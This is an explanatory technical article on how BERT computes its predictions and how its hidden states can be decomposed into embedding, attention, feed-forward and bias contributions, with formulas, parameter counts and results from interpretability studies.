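# How to explain BERT's representations and predictions, from embeddings through transformer layers to the prediction head

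## What BERT computes, from tokens to prediction

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that Google researchers released in October 2018. It takes in a whole passage at once and produces a vector, a list of numbers, for each word or word fragment. A small final component then turns those vectors into a prediction, such as a missing word or a label for the passage. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) reported in *BERT* that the model achieved record scores on eleven language tasks. Much larger systems have long since beaten those scores, but BERT takes little computing power to run and people still build on it. In May 2026 Hugging Face's *BERT release* page listed 67.7 million downloads for the uncased base model.

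Anyone who uses a model like BERT to sort complaints or screen messages may have to explain its predictions. The usual approach is to split the computation into stages and examine what each one contributes. An embedding stage looks up a vector for every token, a stack of transformer layers combines and updates those vectors, and a prediction head turns the result into scores. BERT is small enough that these steps can be written out exactly, and having the formulas makes an explanation much easier to judge.

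Google released BERT in two main sizes. BERT-base has 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector. BERT-large has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per vector. The figures below are for BERT-base, and the parameter counts are for its uncased version, which first converts text to lower case.

### One masked sentence, step by step

Devlin and colleagues illustrate training with the sentence "my dog is hairy". Hide the last word and the input is "my dog is [MASK]".

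A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 30,522 entries. Common words stay whole, while rarer ones are split into word pieces. For example, "flightless" becomes "flight" and "##less", with ## marking a continuation. The tokenizer also adds the special tokens [CLS] at the start and [SEP] at the end, so the example has six tokens: [CLS], my, dog, is, [MASK], [SEP]. Words and tokens often don't match one to one. In the coding tutorial *Bert Inner Workings*, "He hates pineapple pizza." has four words and a full stop but becomes seven tokens, not counting the special tokens. Anyone who wants a score per word therefore has to decide how to combine the pieces.

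In the embedding stage, BERT looks up three learned vectors of 768 numbers for the token at position $t$ and adds them: a word vector $w_t$, a position vector $p_t$, and a segment vector $s_t$ that marks whether the token belongs to the first or second text in a pair. It then applies layer normalisation to the sum.

$$x_t = \mathrm{LN}(w_t + p_t + s_t), \qquad \mathrm{LN}(v) = g \odot \frac{v - m(v)}{s(v)} + b$$

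Here $m(v)$ and $s(v)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's own 768 components, $\odot$ means component-by-component multiplication, and the gain $g$ and bias $b$ are learned. The output is a 6 × 768 table with one row per token, and these rows are the hidden states at layer 0. The layer-0 row for "dog" depends only on the word, its position and its segment. The position vectors are the model's only source of word order, because the later computation doesn't depend on how the rows are arranged.

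**Attention block.** Every layer begins with the one operation through which a token's vector can affect another token's vector. Twelve heads carry it out in parallel. In the formulation of Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, each head multiplies every row by three learned matrices and so gives each token a query, a key and a value of 64 numbers:

$$q_t = x_t W^Q + b^Q, \qquad k_t = x_t W^K + b^K, \qquad v_t = x_t W^V + b^V$$

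The dot product of one token's query with another token's key, divided by $\sqrt{64} = 8$, gives a score for that pair. A softmax exponentiates the six scores in a row and divides each by their sum, which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1. The head's output for a token is then the average of all six values under those weights:

$$\alpha_{t,u} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_u / 8)}{\sum_r \exp(q_t \cdot k_r / 8)}, \qquad a_t = \sum_u \alpha_{t,u}\, v_u$$

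Each head therefore produces a 6 × 6 table of attention weights, and the model's 144 heads together produce 5,184 weights for this short sentence. The row for [MASK] has weights on tokens to its left and right. OpenAI's first GPT model, which had nearly the same architecture and size, did not let a token attend to tokens on its right.

The block then joins the twelve outputs of 64 numbers end to end, which restores a row of 768, and multiplies by one more matrix $W^O$. A residual connection adds the block's input back before the normalisation:

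$$y_t = \mathrm{LN}\left(x_t + (a_t^1 \oplus \dots \oplus a_t^{12})\,W^O + b^O\right)$$

The second half of the layer, the **feed-forward block**, treats each token separately. It expands the token's row from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a non-linear function, and shrinks it back to 768. The same residual connection and normalisation follow.

$$z_t = \mathrm{LN}\left(y_t + \mathrm{GELU}(y_t W_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2\right)$$

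GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. The layer's output $z_t$ is the hidden state at layer 1 and the input to the next layer. Eleven more layers repeat the procedure with their own parameters, and the table keeps its 6 × 768 shape. By the end, each row has passed through 25 layer normalisations, and 24 blocks have each added a vector to it.

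**Masked-word head.** Only the row for [MASK] goes on to the head. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, write its computation in two steps, with $x$ now standing for the layer-12 hidden state:

$$x' = \mathrm{GELU}(x W_{FC} + b_{FC}), \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\mathrm{LN}(x')\,W_{emb} + b_{last}\right)$$

The matrix $W_{emb}$ is the same word table used in the embedding stage. It has 768 rows and 30,522 columns, one column per vocabulary entry, so the head turns 768 numbers into 30,522 logits, which the softmax converts into probabilities. If the model works well here, "hairy" gets a reasonable probability, as does every other word that people use to describe dogs.

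Most people run BERT through the software described in Hugging Face's *BERT* documentation, and its indexing is easy to get wrong. On request, the software returns 13 tables of hidden states, starting with the embedding output, so index 0 is layer 0. It returns the attention weights as 12 tables, with none for the embedding stage, so index 0 there is layer 1. The documentation also warns that a model built from a configuration alone has random weights. The separate blocks in *Bert Inner Workings* are built this way, so the tutorial is useful for checking shapes but not values. Dropout, which zeroes a random tenth of the values during training, also has to be off, or the same sentence will give a different explanation on each run.

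### The pretraining tasks, and the heads that come later

Google trained these parameters on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, with two tasks at the same time.

The masked-word task picks 15% of the tokens in each sequence at random. Each picked token has an 80% chance of being replaced with [MASK], a 10% chance of being replaced with a random token, and a 10% chance of staying unchanged. Training then raises the probability that the model assigns to the original token. Devlin and colleagues mixed the cases because [MASK] never appears in fine-tuning data. Since the input doesn't show which unmasked tokens were picked, training pushes the final hidden vector of every token, masked or not, to carry context.

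The effect appears in the BERT paper's comparison of masking strategies. When pretraining always replaced the tokens to be predicted with [MASK], the score for named-entity recognition (marking names of people, places and organisations) fell from 94.9 to 94.0 with frozen hidden states as features. A fine-tuned model's score on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, barely changed, from 84.2 to 84.3.

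For the next-sentence task, the input is a pair of text spans. In half the pairs, the second span followed the first in the corpus, and in the other half it comes from somewhere else. The model uses only the final [CLS] vector to predict whether the second span followed the first, and it is right 97 to 98% of the time. This is the only task in pretraining that uses the [CLS] vector to represent the whole input, and Devlin and colleagues warn that the vector is not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning.

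Researchers disagree about whether next sentence prediction was worth including. When Devlin and colleagues removed it, BERT's score fell by 3.5 points on a test of whether a sentence answers a question, but by only half a point on MNLI. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) leaves the task out of its encoder's training, citing later studies that found no improvement from it.

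After pretraining, a user normally replaces the masked-word head with a new one and fine-tunes the whole model on labelled examples. A classification head works on the [CLS] vector. In the common implementation, the pooler (a linear map followed by tanh) transforms that vector before a classifier scores the labels. A token-labelling head applies a classifier to each token's final vector. An answer-span head scores every token as a possible start and a possible end of the answer, using two new vectors that add only 1,536 parameters in total.

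Until fine-tuning happens, the weights of a new classifier are random. *Bert Inner Workings* shows what that looks like. Its untrained sentiment classifier gives "I love cats!" logits of 0.27 for negative and −0.18 for positive, and gives "He hates pineapple pizza." 0.22 and −0.08. Both come out negative, with hardly any difference between them. An attribution method would happily run on this model and return a score for every token, but the scores would describe a random classifier. (The software prints a warning that some weights are new. It is worth reading.)

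### Counting the parameters

The sizes in Hugging Face's documentation are enough to reproduce the count for the uncased base model.

| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Word table | 30,522 × 768 | 23,440,896 |
| Position table | 512 × 768 | 393,216 |
| Segment table | 2 × 768 | 1,536 |
| Normalisation after the embeddings | 2 × 768 | 1,536 |
| **Embedding stage** | | **23,837,184** |
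| Attention block, with its normalisation | 4 × (768 × 768 + 768) + 1,536 | 2,363,904 |
| Feed-forward block, with its normalisation | 2 × (768 × 3,072) + 3,072 + 768 + 1,536 | 4,723,968 |
| **One transformer layer** | | **7,087,872** |
| **Twelve layers** | 12 × 7,087,872 | **85,054,464** |
| **Pooler** | 768 × 768 + 768 | **590,592** |
| **Total** | | **109,482,240** |

This total leaves out the masked-word head, which adds 622,650 parameters: a 768 × 768 map with its bias, one normalisation, and a bias for each of the 30,522 logits. The head reuses the word table instead of adding a second copy. The next-sentence classifier adds another 1,538 parameters, bringing the complete pretraining model to 110,106,428, which agrees with the 110 million that Devlin and colleagues give.

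The embedding stage holds 21.8% of the 109 million parameters, the attention blocks 25.9%, the feed-forward blocks 51.8% and the pooler 0.5%. These shares differ from each part's share of the computation. To embed "my dog is [MASK]", the model fetches six rows of the word table, 4,608 of its 23 million numbers, and the other rows have no effect on the six vectors at layer 0. The matrices in the layers, by contrast, act on every token of every input.

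Measurements of the vectors themselves support the same conclusion. Mickus and colleagues split BERT's hidden states into four parts and measured each part's share of the whole. The part that comes directly from the embedding stage dominates at first but shrinks to 4.5% by layer 12. The part that comes from bias vectors and the mean shifts of the normalisations makes up as much as 23% of the final hidden state, although it involves fewer than 47,000 learned biases, about 0.04% of the model's parameters.

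I would not swap one ranking for the other, though.

The size of a part within a vector doesn't measure its effect on the prediction. A small part can change the predicted word when the top candidates have close scores, while a large part can raise every candidate's score equally and leave the prediction unchanged.

### Three meanings of "this stage contributes"

Someone who says that a stage of BERT contributes grammatical information, for example, may mean any of three things. They may mean that the vector at that stage *holds* the information, so that it could be recovered from the vector alone. They may mean that a component in that block *added* the information, which was not already there. Or they may mean that the prediction *depends* on the information and would change if the information did. People easily confuse these claims because they sound alike in ordinary speech.

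In the example sentence, the layer-12 vector for "dog" very probably holds the word's identity, given how pretraining treats unmasked tokens, and the attention and feed-forward blocks of layer 12 both added something to it. Yet the prediction for [MASK] does not depend on this vector, because the head takes only the [MASK] row and there is no later layer in which attention could carry information from "dog" to [MASK]. Replacing the layer-12 vector for "dog" with zeros would leave all 30,522 probabilities unchanged. The word "dog" may well affect the prediction, but only through its vectors at layers 0 to 11.

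Word frequency shows the opposite pattern. Kobayashi and colleagues ran the cased version of BERT-base on 5,000 web texts with masked tokens, averaged its predictions, and compared the average with how often each word occurs in the training corpus. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they are identical, was 0.20. When they removed the bias in the head's layer normalisation, a vector of 768 numbers, the divergence rose to 0.39 as probability shifted from common words to rare ones. The predictions therefore depend on this bias, which the head adds.

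Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that the frequency shift is absent from the vectors just before BERT adds the bias, because those vectors are nearly at right angles to it, with an average absolute cosine of 0.08. That conclusion seems a little too strong. Two random directions in 768 dimensions would average about 0.03, and information about frequency could lie along some other direction, which a cosine with the bias would miss. Whatever the cosine, the bias is the same for every token in every sentence, so adding it changes the prediction but gives a linear classifier no new information about the input.

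Each claim has its own family of methods. Probes test what information a vector holds. An investigator freezes BERT, trains a small classifier on its hidden states, and checks whether the classifier can recover a given property. Decomposition shows what a component added to a hidden state, which is possible because residual connections build each hidden state by addition. Attribution methods and interventions examine what a prediction depends on. Attribution methods score tokens or components for their part in one prediction, while interventions remove or replace an internal vector and rerun the rest of the model.

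A result from one family does not settle a claim about another, and even within a family it is easy to attribute a result to the wrong source. Devlin and colleagues trained a name recogniser on frozen vectors. It scored 91.0 with layer 0 alone, 94.9 with layer 12, and 96.1 with the last four layers together, close to the 96.4 of full fine-tuning. Layer 0 vectors cannot contain any context, but the recogniser included a two-layer recurrent network that can combine neighbouring words by itself, so some of the 91.0 is due to the recogniser rather than the vectors.

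### How later encoders differ

Newer encoders have changed several of these details. ModernBERT (Warner and colleagues) has no position table. It uses rotary positions, which rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, so no position vector enters the sum at layer 0. It normalises the input to each block rather than the sum that comes out, so the residual path carries a running total that is not rescaled between layers. Two thirds of its layers restrict attention to a sliding window of 128 tokens, and a gated function replaces plain GELU in the feed-forward blocks. It also drops nearly all biases, including every bias in the layer normalisations. Results about BERT's position vectors, or about the share of a hidden state that comes from biases, need retesting before anyone applies them to such a model. The frequency experiment cannot be repeated in the same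 form, because Warner and colleagues kept only the bias on the final word scores, guessing that it might offset a drawback of sharing the word table.

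## Splitting a hidden state into the parts each component added

Every block in BERT adds a vector to its input, so a hidden state should come apart again into what the embedding stage supplied and what the 24 blocks added. Layer normalisation complicates this. It follows every addition, and normalising a sum doesn't give the same result as normalising the parts and adding them up. Mickus and colleagues got round the problem and wrote a token's hidden state $e_t$ as a sum of four vectors:

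$$e_t = i_t + h_t + f_t + c_t$$

The input term $i_t$ comes from the embedding stage, the attention term $h_t$ from all the attention blocks together, and the feed-forward term $f_t$ from all the feed-forward blocks. The bias term $c_t$ collects learned offsets and the mean shifts of the normalisations. The four terms add up to the hidden state, up to rounding error. Drawing conclusions about BERT from their sizes is harder and depends on how the split works.

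### Making layer normalisation linear

Of the two numbers that layer normalisation computes from a vector $v$, the mean $m(v)$ causes no difficulty, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. The standard deviation $s(v)$ does, because two parts of $v$ can reinforce or cancel each other. But once BERT has processed a sentence, $m(v)$ and $s(v)$ are just two known numbers for each token at each normalisation. Hold them constant, write $k$ for the gain divided by the standard deviation, $g / s(v)$, and a sum of two parts goes through like this:

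$$\mathrm{LN}(v_1 + v_2) = k \odot v_1 + k \odot v_2 - m(v)\,k + b$$

Both parts get the same multiplier, and the last two pieces, the mean shift and the learned bias $b$, go into the bias term. The output stays the same because the constants are the values the model computed. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes fixing the standard deviation this way as a widely used step in tracing a model's scores back to its components.

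Holding the standard deviation fixed can attribute part of the output to a vector even when removing that vector would leave the output unchanged. In an invented example, $v_1 = (2, 2, -2, -2)$ and $v_2 = (1, 1, -1, -1)$, every gain is 1 and every bias is 0. The vectors sum to $(3, 3, -3, -3)$, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 3, so the normalised output is $(1, 1, -1, -1)$. With the standard deviation held at 3, two thirds of that output come from $v_1$ and one third from $v_2$. If we remove $v_2$ and normalise again, the standard deviation drops to 2 and the output is still $(1, 1, -1, -1)$.

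### Following one token through a layer

The rest is bookkeeping. At layer 0, before any block has run, only two terms exist:

$$i_t = k_0 \odot (w_t + p_t + s_t), \qquad c_t = b_0 - m_0\,k_0, \qquad h_t = f_t = 0$$

The subscript 0 marks the normalisation in the embedding stage, and $s_t$ is the segment vector.

The attention block needs one rearrangement first. Each head averages value vectors of the form $x_u W^V + b^V$ under weights that sum to 1. Averaging a constant returns the constant, so the value bias comes out of every head unchanged, whatever the attention weights are. The block's output therefore splits into a part that depends on the tokens, $\tilde{a}_t$, and an offset $\beta$ that is the same for every token of every sentence:

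$$\tilde{a}_t = \Big(\bigoplus_{j=1}^{12} \sum_u \alpha^j_{t,u}\, x_u W^V_j\Big) W^O, \qquad \beta = \Big(\bigoplus_{j=1}^{12} b^V_j\Big) W^O + b^O$$

After the attention block and its normalisation, the four terms become

$$i_t \leftarrow k \odot i_t, \quad h_t \leftarrow k \odot (h_t + \tilde{a}_t), \quad f_t \leftarrow k \odot f_t, \quad c_t \leftarrow k \odot (c_t + \beta) - m\,k + b$$

The feed-forward block works the same way. Its token-dependent output is $\tilde{f}_t = \mathrm{GELU}(y_t W_1 + b_1)\,W_2$, which joins the feed-forward term, while its output bias $b_2$ joins the bias term. With $k'$, $m'$ and $b'$ for the second normalisation:

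$$i_t \leftarrow k' \odot i_t, \quad h_t \leftarrow k' \odot h_t, \quad f_t \leftarrow k' \odot (f_t + \tilde{f}_t), \quad c_t \leftarrow k' \odot (c_t + b_2) - m'k' + b'$$

Eleven more layers repeat these updates. The multipliers pile up along the way, and it helps to give their products a name. Number the 25 normalisations from 0 to 24 and let $K_n = k_n \odot k_{n+1} \odot \dots \odot k_{24}$ be everything that multiplies a vector from normalisation $n$ onwards. At layer 12 the first three terms are then

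$$i_t = K_0 \odot (w_t + p_t + s_t), \qquad h_t = \sum_{l=1}^{12} K_{2l-1} \odot \tilde{a}_{l,t}, \qquad f_t = \sum_{l=1}^{12} K_{2l} \odot \tilde{f}_{l,t}$$

and the bias term is

$$c_t = \sum_{n=0}^{24} \left(K_{n+1} \odot b_n - m_n K_n\right) + \sum_{l=1}^{12} \left(K_{2l-1} \odot \beta_l + K_{2l} \odot b_{2,l}\right)$$

where $K_{25}$ is a vector of ones.

Computing the split requires running BERT with dropout off, recording the attention weights and the mean and standard deviation at each normalisation, and updating four vectors per token instead of one. The recorded standard deviation must include the small constant that the software adds inside the square root. The four vectors should then sum to the hidden state, and Mickus and colleagues found agreement to within $10^{-7}$. On other models, Mickus and Vázquez (2023), in *Why bother with geometry?*, needed 64-bit numbers to stay within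 their error tolerance. Comparing the sum with the hidden state reveals a missing piece, but not one assigned to the wrong vector, such as value biases left in the attention term.

### What each term collects

The input term $i_t$ is the simplest. Its multiplier consists of learned gains, which are the same for every input, divided by a product of standard deviations, which is a single number for each token. The word, its position and its segment therefore determine the direction of $i_t$, and the rest of the sentence affects only its length.

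The attention term includes more than what the token took from its context. A token also attends to itself, so the term includes whatever a head copies back from the token's own vector. Because heads read complete hidden states, the term can also include what feed-forward blocks added in earlier layers. If a feed-forward block in layer 3 adds something to the vector for "dog" and a head in layer 4 carries it to [MASK], the split assigns it to the attention term of [MASK].

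The feed-forward term has the opposite problem. In "my dog is [MASK]", the [MASK] row at layer 0 contains no information about the other words. Suppose a feed-forward block in layer 8 pushes the vector towards "hairy". The push counts as feed-forward output, even though it depends on information about the dog that an attention block had already brought in. The four terms show which kind of component added each vector, but not where the information behind it came from.

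The bias term varies from token to token. Its learned offsets are the same for every token, but the multipliers applied to them and the mean shifts are not. Every bias term is a combination of the same 50 fixed vectors, two for each normalisation, with weights that depend on the token. The term excludes some of BERT's biases. Query and key biases act inside the attention weights, and $b_1$ acts inside the GELU, so their effects stay in the attention and feed-forward terms.

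Placing the mean shifts in $c_t$ is a choice. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so one could equally subtract each term's own mean from it, which would change the size of the bias term. Other methods handle the biases differently. For example, *DecompX* (2023) tracks individual input tokens and distributes the biases among them, leaving no separate bias term.

### A measure of each term's share

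A sum of four 768-number vectors is hard to look at, so Mickus and colleagues reduce each term to one number. They take the dot product of the term with the total and divide by the squared length of the total:

$$\mu(e_t, v) = \frac{e_t \cdot v}{\lVert e_t \rVert^2}$$

The four shares add up to 1 because the four dot products add up to $e_t \cdot e_t$. Each share equals the cosine between the term and the hidden state, multiplied by the ratio of the term's length to the hidden state's length. A term at right angles to the hidden state therefore gets a share of zero, however long it is. A term that points against the hidden state gets a negative share, and another term's share can then exceed 1, so the shares can be read as percentages only when none is negative.

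An invented two-dimensional example shows what the measure captures. The terms sum to $(3, 1)$, whose squared length is 10. The last column is based on a hypothetical linear classifier that scores a label by taking the dot product of the hidden state and the weights $(-1, 4)$.

| Term | Vector | Dot product with (3, 1) | Share | Contribution to the label score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.2 |
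| Attention | (0.8, 0.4) | 2.8 | 0.28 | 0.8 |
| Feed-forward | (1.5, 0.2) | 4.7 | 0.47 | −0.7 |
| Bias | (0.5, 0.3) | 1.8 | 0.18 | 0.7 |
| Total | (3, 1) | 10 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

The feed-forward term makes up almost half of the vector but lowers the score. The label gets most of its support from attention and biases, whose shares are much smaller. This can happen because the shares are measured along the direction of the hidden state, while the classifier scores the hidden state along its own direction, and the two directions may have little to do with each other. Both columns can be computed from the same split, but anyone explaining a prediction should compute the last one.

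### The shares in BERT-base

Mickus and colleagues measured the shares in uncased BERT-base on 10,000 English sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament, nearly 900,000 tokens. The input term's share falls to 0.045, and the feed-forward term's share is 0.4 or more in most layers. Attention's average share never exceeds 0.3 in any layer and is only slightly larger than the bias term's through much of the network. The bias term is the largest of the four at layer 11, and its share is up to 0.23 at the end.

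Mickus and colleagues question the large literature on BERT's attention, asking whether anyone can explain a transformer by looking at attention alone if attention accounts for 30% of the hidden state. Attention alone surely isn't enough, but the 30% share isn't the reason. For a [MASK] token, all information about the surrounding words arrives through attention, whatever share of the final vector the attention blocks added directly. A study that left out attention couldn't explain how "dog" affects the missing word.

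Part of the gap between attention and feed-forward also comes from the order of operations. Within each layer, the feed-forward block comes after attention, so its output goes through one fewer normalisation. The number of normalisations varies far more between layers. Attention output from layer 1 goes through 24 before the final hidden state, compared with two for attention output from layer 12. If every normalisation multiplied its input by 0.9, the layer-1 output would keep 8% of its length and the layer-12 output 81%.

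Research on training has found the same effect. *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers* (2020) measured how much each layer's output relies on earlier blocks in a six-layer translation model. Throughout training, the most recent block carried more weight in the version that normalises after each block, as BERT does, than in the version that normalises each block's input. *Mix-LN* (2024) attributes the fading of gradients in the early layers of networks that normalise after each block to the same accumulating product of $1/s$ factors.

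An early block's output makes up only a small share of the last hidden state, but that share is a poor measure of the block's influence. Layer 2 receives layer 1's output before later normalisations shrink it, and whatever layer 2 computes from it counts as layer 2's contribution.

### Which terms reveal the missing word

To test how useful the terms are for prediction, Mickus and colleagues tried to recover masked words from each term and from every combination of terms. They selected and masked tokens in their sample as in BERT's pretraining, then fed the terms to two kinds of readout. One was the output layer BERT had learned in pretraining. The other was a linear classifier trained from scratch on each term or combination, with results averaged over five runs.

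| Terms given to the readout | BERT's own head, accuracy (%) | New linear readout, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3.08 | 15.06 |
| Attention | 39.64 | 49.28 |
| Feed-forward | 1.36 | 53.77 |
| Bias | 4.44 | 9.72 |
| Attention + feed-forward | 22.20 | 55.51 |
| Attention + bias | 35.69 | 49.04 |
| Feed-forward + bias | 48.78 | 53.69 |
| All except input | 57.17 | 55.53 |
| All except attention | 49.41 | 54.03 |
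| All except feed-forward | 35.23 | 49.33 |
| All except bias | 32.45 | 55.49 |
| All four | 57.33 | 55.69 |

Of the four terms, the feed-forward term on its own predicts the missing word worst with BERT's own head and best with a new readout. The term clearly contains information about the missing word, but the existing head can't extract it.

The reason is that the head was trained on complete hidden states, and a single term lies in a different part of the space. Suppose hidden states are single numbers, and a head predicts "cat" for negative numbers and "dog" for positive ones. The feed-forward blocks produce 5 when the answer is "cat" and 7 when it is "dog", and the biases always add −6. The full sums are −1 and 1, so the head is always right. Without the biases, its input is 5 or 7, so it always predicts "dog". A new readout trained on the feed-forward numbers alone would put its boundary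 at 6 and always be right.

BERT seems to behave much like this. With the old head, adding the bias term raises the feed-forward term's accuracy from 1.36% to 48.78%, but with a new readout it makes no difference. The attention results also fit. With the old head, attention alone reaches 39.64%. Adding only the feed-forward term lowers this to 22.20%, and adding only the biases lowers it to 35.69%, but adding both raises it to 57.17%. The simplest explanation is that the two terms contain offsets that largely cancel along the directions the head uses. Mickus and colleagues did not measure the cancellation itself, so this is an inference from the accuracies.

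The bottom half of the table gives a different ranking. With BERT's own head, removing the bias term from the full sum lowers accuracy by 24.9 points, removing feed-forward by 22.1, removing attention by 7.9 and removing the input term by 0.2. The bias term is close to useless alone, but removing it does the most damage. Removing the biases moves the vector outside the region the head was trained on, and a missing offset can interfere with reading information that other terms hold. The drop therefore doesn't show that the biases encode a quarter of the answers.

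Copying and word frequency explain the input term's scores. Among the selected tokens, 10% keep their original word, so the input term contains the answer. For the 80% that are masked, it contains only the vectors for [MASK], a position and a segment, so the best guess is the most frequent target, "the", which makes up 6% of the test cases. A readout that copied visible words and guessed "the" for every masked one would score about 14.8%, close to the measured 15.06%. The input term apparently contributes nothing about a masked word beyond this frequency-based guess.

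Even the bias term reaches 9.72% accuracy, above the 6% baseline. Its offsets are the same everywhere, so the extra accuracy must come from the means and standard deviations that scale them. Mickus and colleagues take this as a sign that the magnitude of a hidden state carries some meaning.

The new readouts had about 108,000 training examples for learning to choose among 30,522 vocabulary entries. Even with all four terms, they score more than 1.5 points below BERT's own head. More training would probably raise their scores, so what they recover from a single term is best taken as a lower limit on what can be recovered from it.

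### Word senses and names

The terms rank differently when the task is to distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word. Mickus and colleagues tested this on SemCor, a collection of English texts in which annotators marked the sense of each word. One test finds the five nearest vectors for the same word and takes the most common sense among them. The other trains a two-layer classifier with a separate second layer for each word. Always choosing the most frequent sense gives 57% accuracy.

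| Terms used | Nearest neighbours, accuracy (%) | Trained classifier, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 54.36 | 58.09 |
| Attention | 64.07 | 66.68 |
| Feed-forward | 62.45 | 64.62 |
| Bias | 55.40 | 57.32 |
| All except feed-forward | 64.44 | 66.69 |
| All four | 63.94 | 65.95 |

Attention does best of the single terms and even better than the full hidden state, though the margins are small. Its lead over the full hidden state is 0.7 points with the classifier, which is more than the variation between training runs, and a negligible 0.1 points with nearest neighbours. The feed-forward term holds most of the same information, and classifiers trained on the two terms mostly make the same predictions.

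The training task is one plausible reason for the reversal. BERT is trained to predict missing words, and "bank" is the right answer whether the sentence is about money or a river. A vector specialised for predicting words therefore doesn't have to distinguish the two senses. The surrounding words do distinguish them, and attention adds information from those words.

The evidence from named-entity recognition is weaker. On a small collection of social media posts, simple classifiers scored 32.9 (out of 100, averaged over entity types) with the pretrained model's attention term and 30.8 with its feed-forward term. But scores for one combination of terms ranged from 13.6 to 34.0 over five runs, so a two-point gap means little. Mickus and colleagues suggest that the feed-forward term may be superfluous for this task, but testing this would require a larger dataset.

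### Dependence between the terms

Mickus and colleagues note that the four terms in the formula's sum are interdependent. The standard deviations and attention weights depend on everything computed before them, and the derivation holds both at their observed values. Changing the input term would change all the others. The equation describes one hidden state that BERT has already computed, and doesn't predict what BERT would do if a term were missing.

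In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured how far off such a prediction can be in GPT-2 Small, a left-to-right language model of about BERT's size. They computed each attention head's contribution to the score of the correct next word in two ways. The first held the scale of the final normalisation fixed. The second subtracted the head's output and reran the final normalisation, which gives the true direct effect. Over 1,000 text sequences, the two results differed by 49% of the average size of the true effect (95% confidence interval: 30 to 66%).

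Baroni and colleagues then fine-tuned a copy of the model without layer normalisation, and the error was exactly zero. A second copy, fine-tuned with layer normalisation, had an error of 58%, so the fine-tuning itself didn't cause the improvement.

The 49% figure does not carry over to BERT. GPT-2 normalises the input to each block, so its running total passes through only one normalisation before the output. In BERT, an early contribution passes through as many as 25, plus one more inside the masked-word head. The errors from holding the scales fixed might compound or partly cancel. Either way, a term's contribution to a BERT score under fixed scales is a poor substitute for removing the term and running the rest of the model.

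Some terms can be split further than others. With the attention weights held fixed, the attention term divides exactly into a part for each layer, head and source token. The feed-forward term, which has the largest share, divides only by layer, because the GELU is nonlinear and the input, attention and bias parts can't be passed through a block separately. Mickus and colleagues tested whether BERT had learned to stay in the range of large inputs, where GELU is nearly linear, by fitting the best linear map from each block's input to its output on all 900,000 tokens. These maps left 30 to 60% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer.

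Mickus and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to describe each layer by what it adds, because Zhao and colleagues found in 2021 that transformer layers tolerate some reordering. This is only a partial defence, since layers that tolerate reordering can still depend heavily on their input. For a [MASK] token, the choice of which word to add can only come from the input.

### Do the shares mean anything for another model?

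All the BERT measurements above start from a single pretrained model. Mickus and Vázquez asked whether such results generalize to other models. They trained six systems to translate into English. Three used the same Russian data and differed only in their random seed, and the others used Slavic, Indo-European or broadly multilingual data. They studied the decoders, which generate the translation. A decoder has two kinds of attention, one for the source text and one for the translation so far, so its hidden states split into five terms. They also split the hidden states a second way, by whether each contribution originates in the source text, the translation or the biases.

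For each term they recorded its relative length and its cosine with the hidden state, whose product is the term's share, and tracked both through training. Changes in these numbers often correlated with changes in translation quality over the whole test set, but the strength of the correlation varied widely between seeds. For the cosine of the bias term, it was 0.10 in one Russian model and 0.41 in another. The correlations were often much lower for individual sentences, which makes it harder to explain a single output this way.

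If the shares reflected the task and the data, the three Russian models should resemble one another more than they resemble the rest, but only about half of the statistical comparisons showed this, and none of those based on the second decomposition did. The differences between seeds were often about as large as the differences between training sets. Mickus and Vázquez conclude that the geometry of hidden states reflects the particular model more than the sentence.

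The study used only three seeds, and it tested translation decoders rather than BERT. It also measured only lengths and angles, so it doesn't show whether the accuracy results, such as the advantage of attention for word senses, would recur in a second BERT. The algebra holds for any model with this architecture, but a share such as 0.3 for attention applies only to one set of trained weights and has to be measured again for a different BERT.

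## Testing what the embedding stage supplies

The shrinking share of the input term shows only how much of each later vector comes directly from the embedding stage. Other tests are needed to find out what information that stage supplied about a word, its position and its segment, and whether later layers retain it.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) proves that BERT's vectors for a sentence hold no more information about its grammar than the sentence itself, and exactly as much if BERT never gives two different sentences the same vectors. The same reasoning applies at layer 0, where the six rows for "my dog is [MASK]" are already enough to identify every word and its position. The layers can't add to this information, but they can move it between rows.

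### Word identity and word frequency

The simplest test of a word vector is to list the nearest other rows of the word table by cosine similarity. Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) did this in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, using a BERT fine-tuned on film reviews. The nearest words to "ashamed" were "embarrassed", "proud", "shame" and "afraid". "Proud" is almost the opposite of "ashamed" but occurs in similar sentences, so closeness in the word table is better evidence of similar use than of similar meaning.

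A word's row also reflects how rare the word is. Search engines measure rarity by inverse document frequency (IDF), which is minus the logarithm of the share of documents that contain the word. With natural logarithms, a word in half of all documents has an IDF of 0.7, and a word in one document out of 10,000 has an IDF of 9.2. To test for it, *Finding Inverse Document Frequency Information in BERT* (2022) fits a linear regression at each layer $l$ that predicts a token's IDF from its vector $z_i^l$:

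$$\mathrm{IDF}^l_{\text{pred}} = w^l \cdot z_i^l + b^l$$

The true rarity values come from MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries and web passages, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true values on test queries. A repeat of this test should hold out whole words as well as whole queries. "What" occurs in many queries, so the regression can learn its value in training and reuse it in the test. A high correlation at layer 6 also wouldn't mean that layer 6 computes rarity, because the vector may have kept that information from layer 0.

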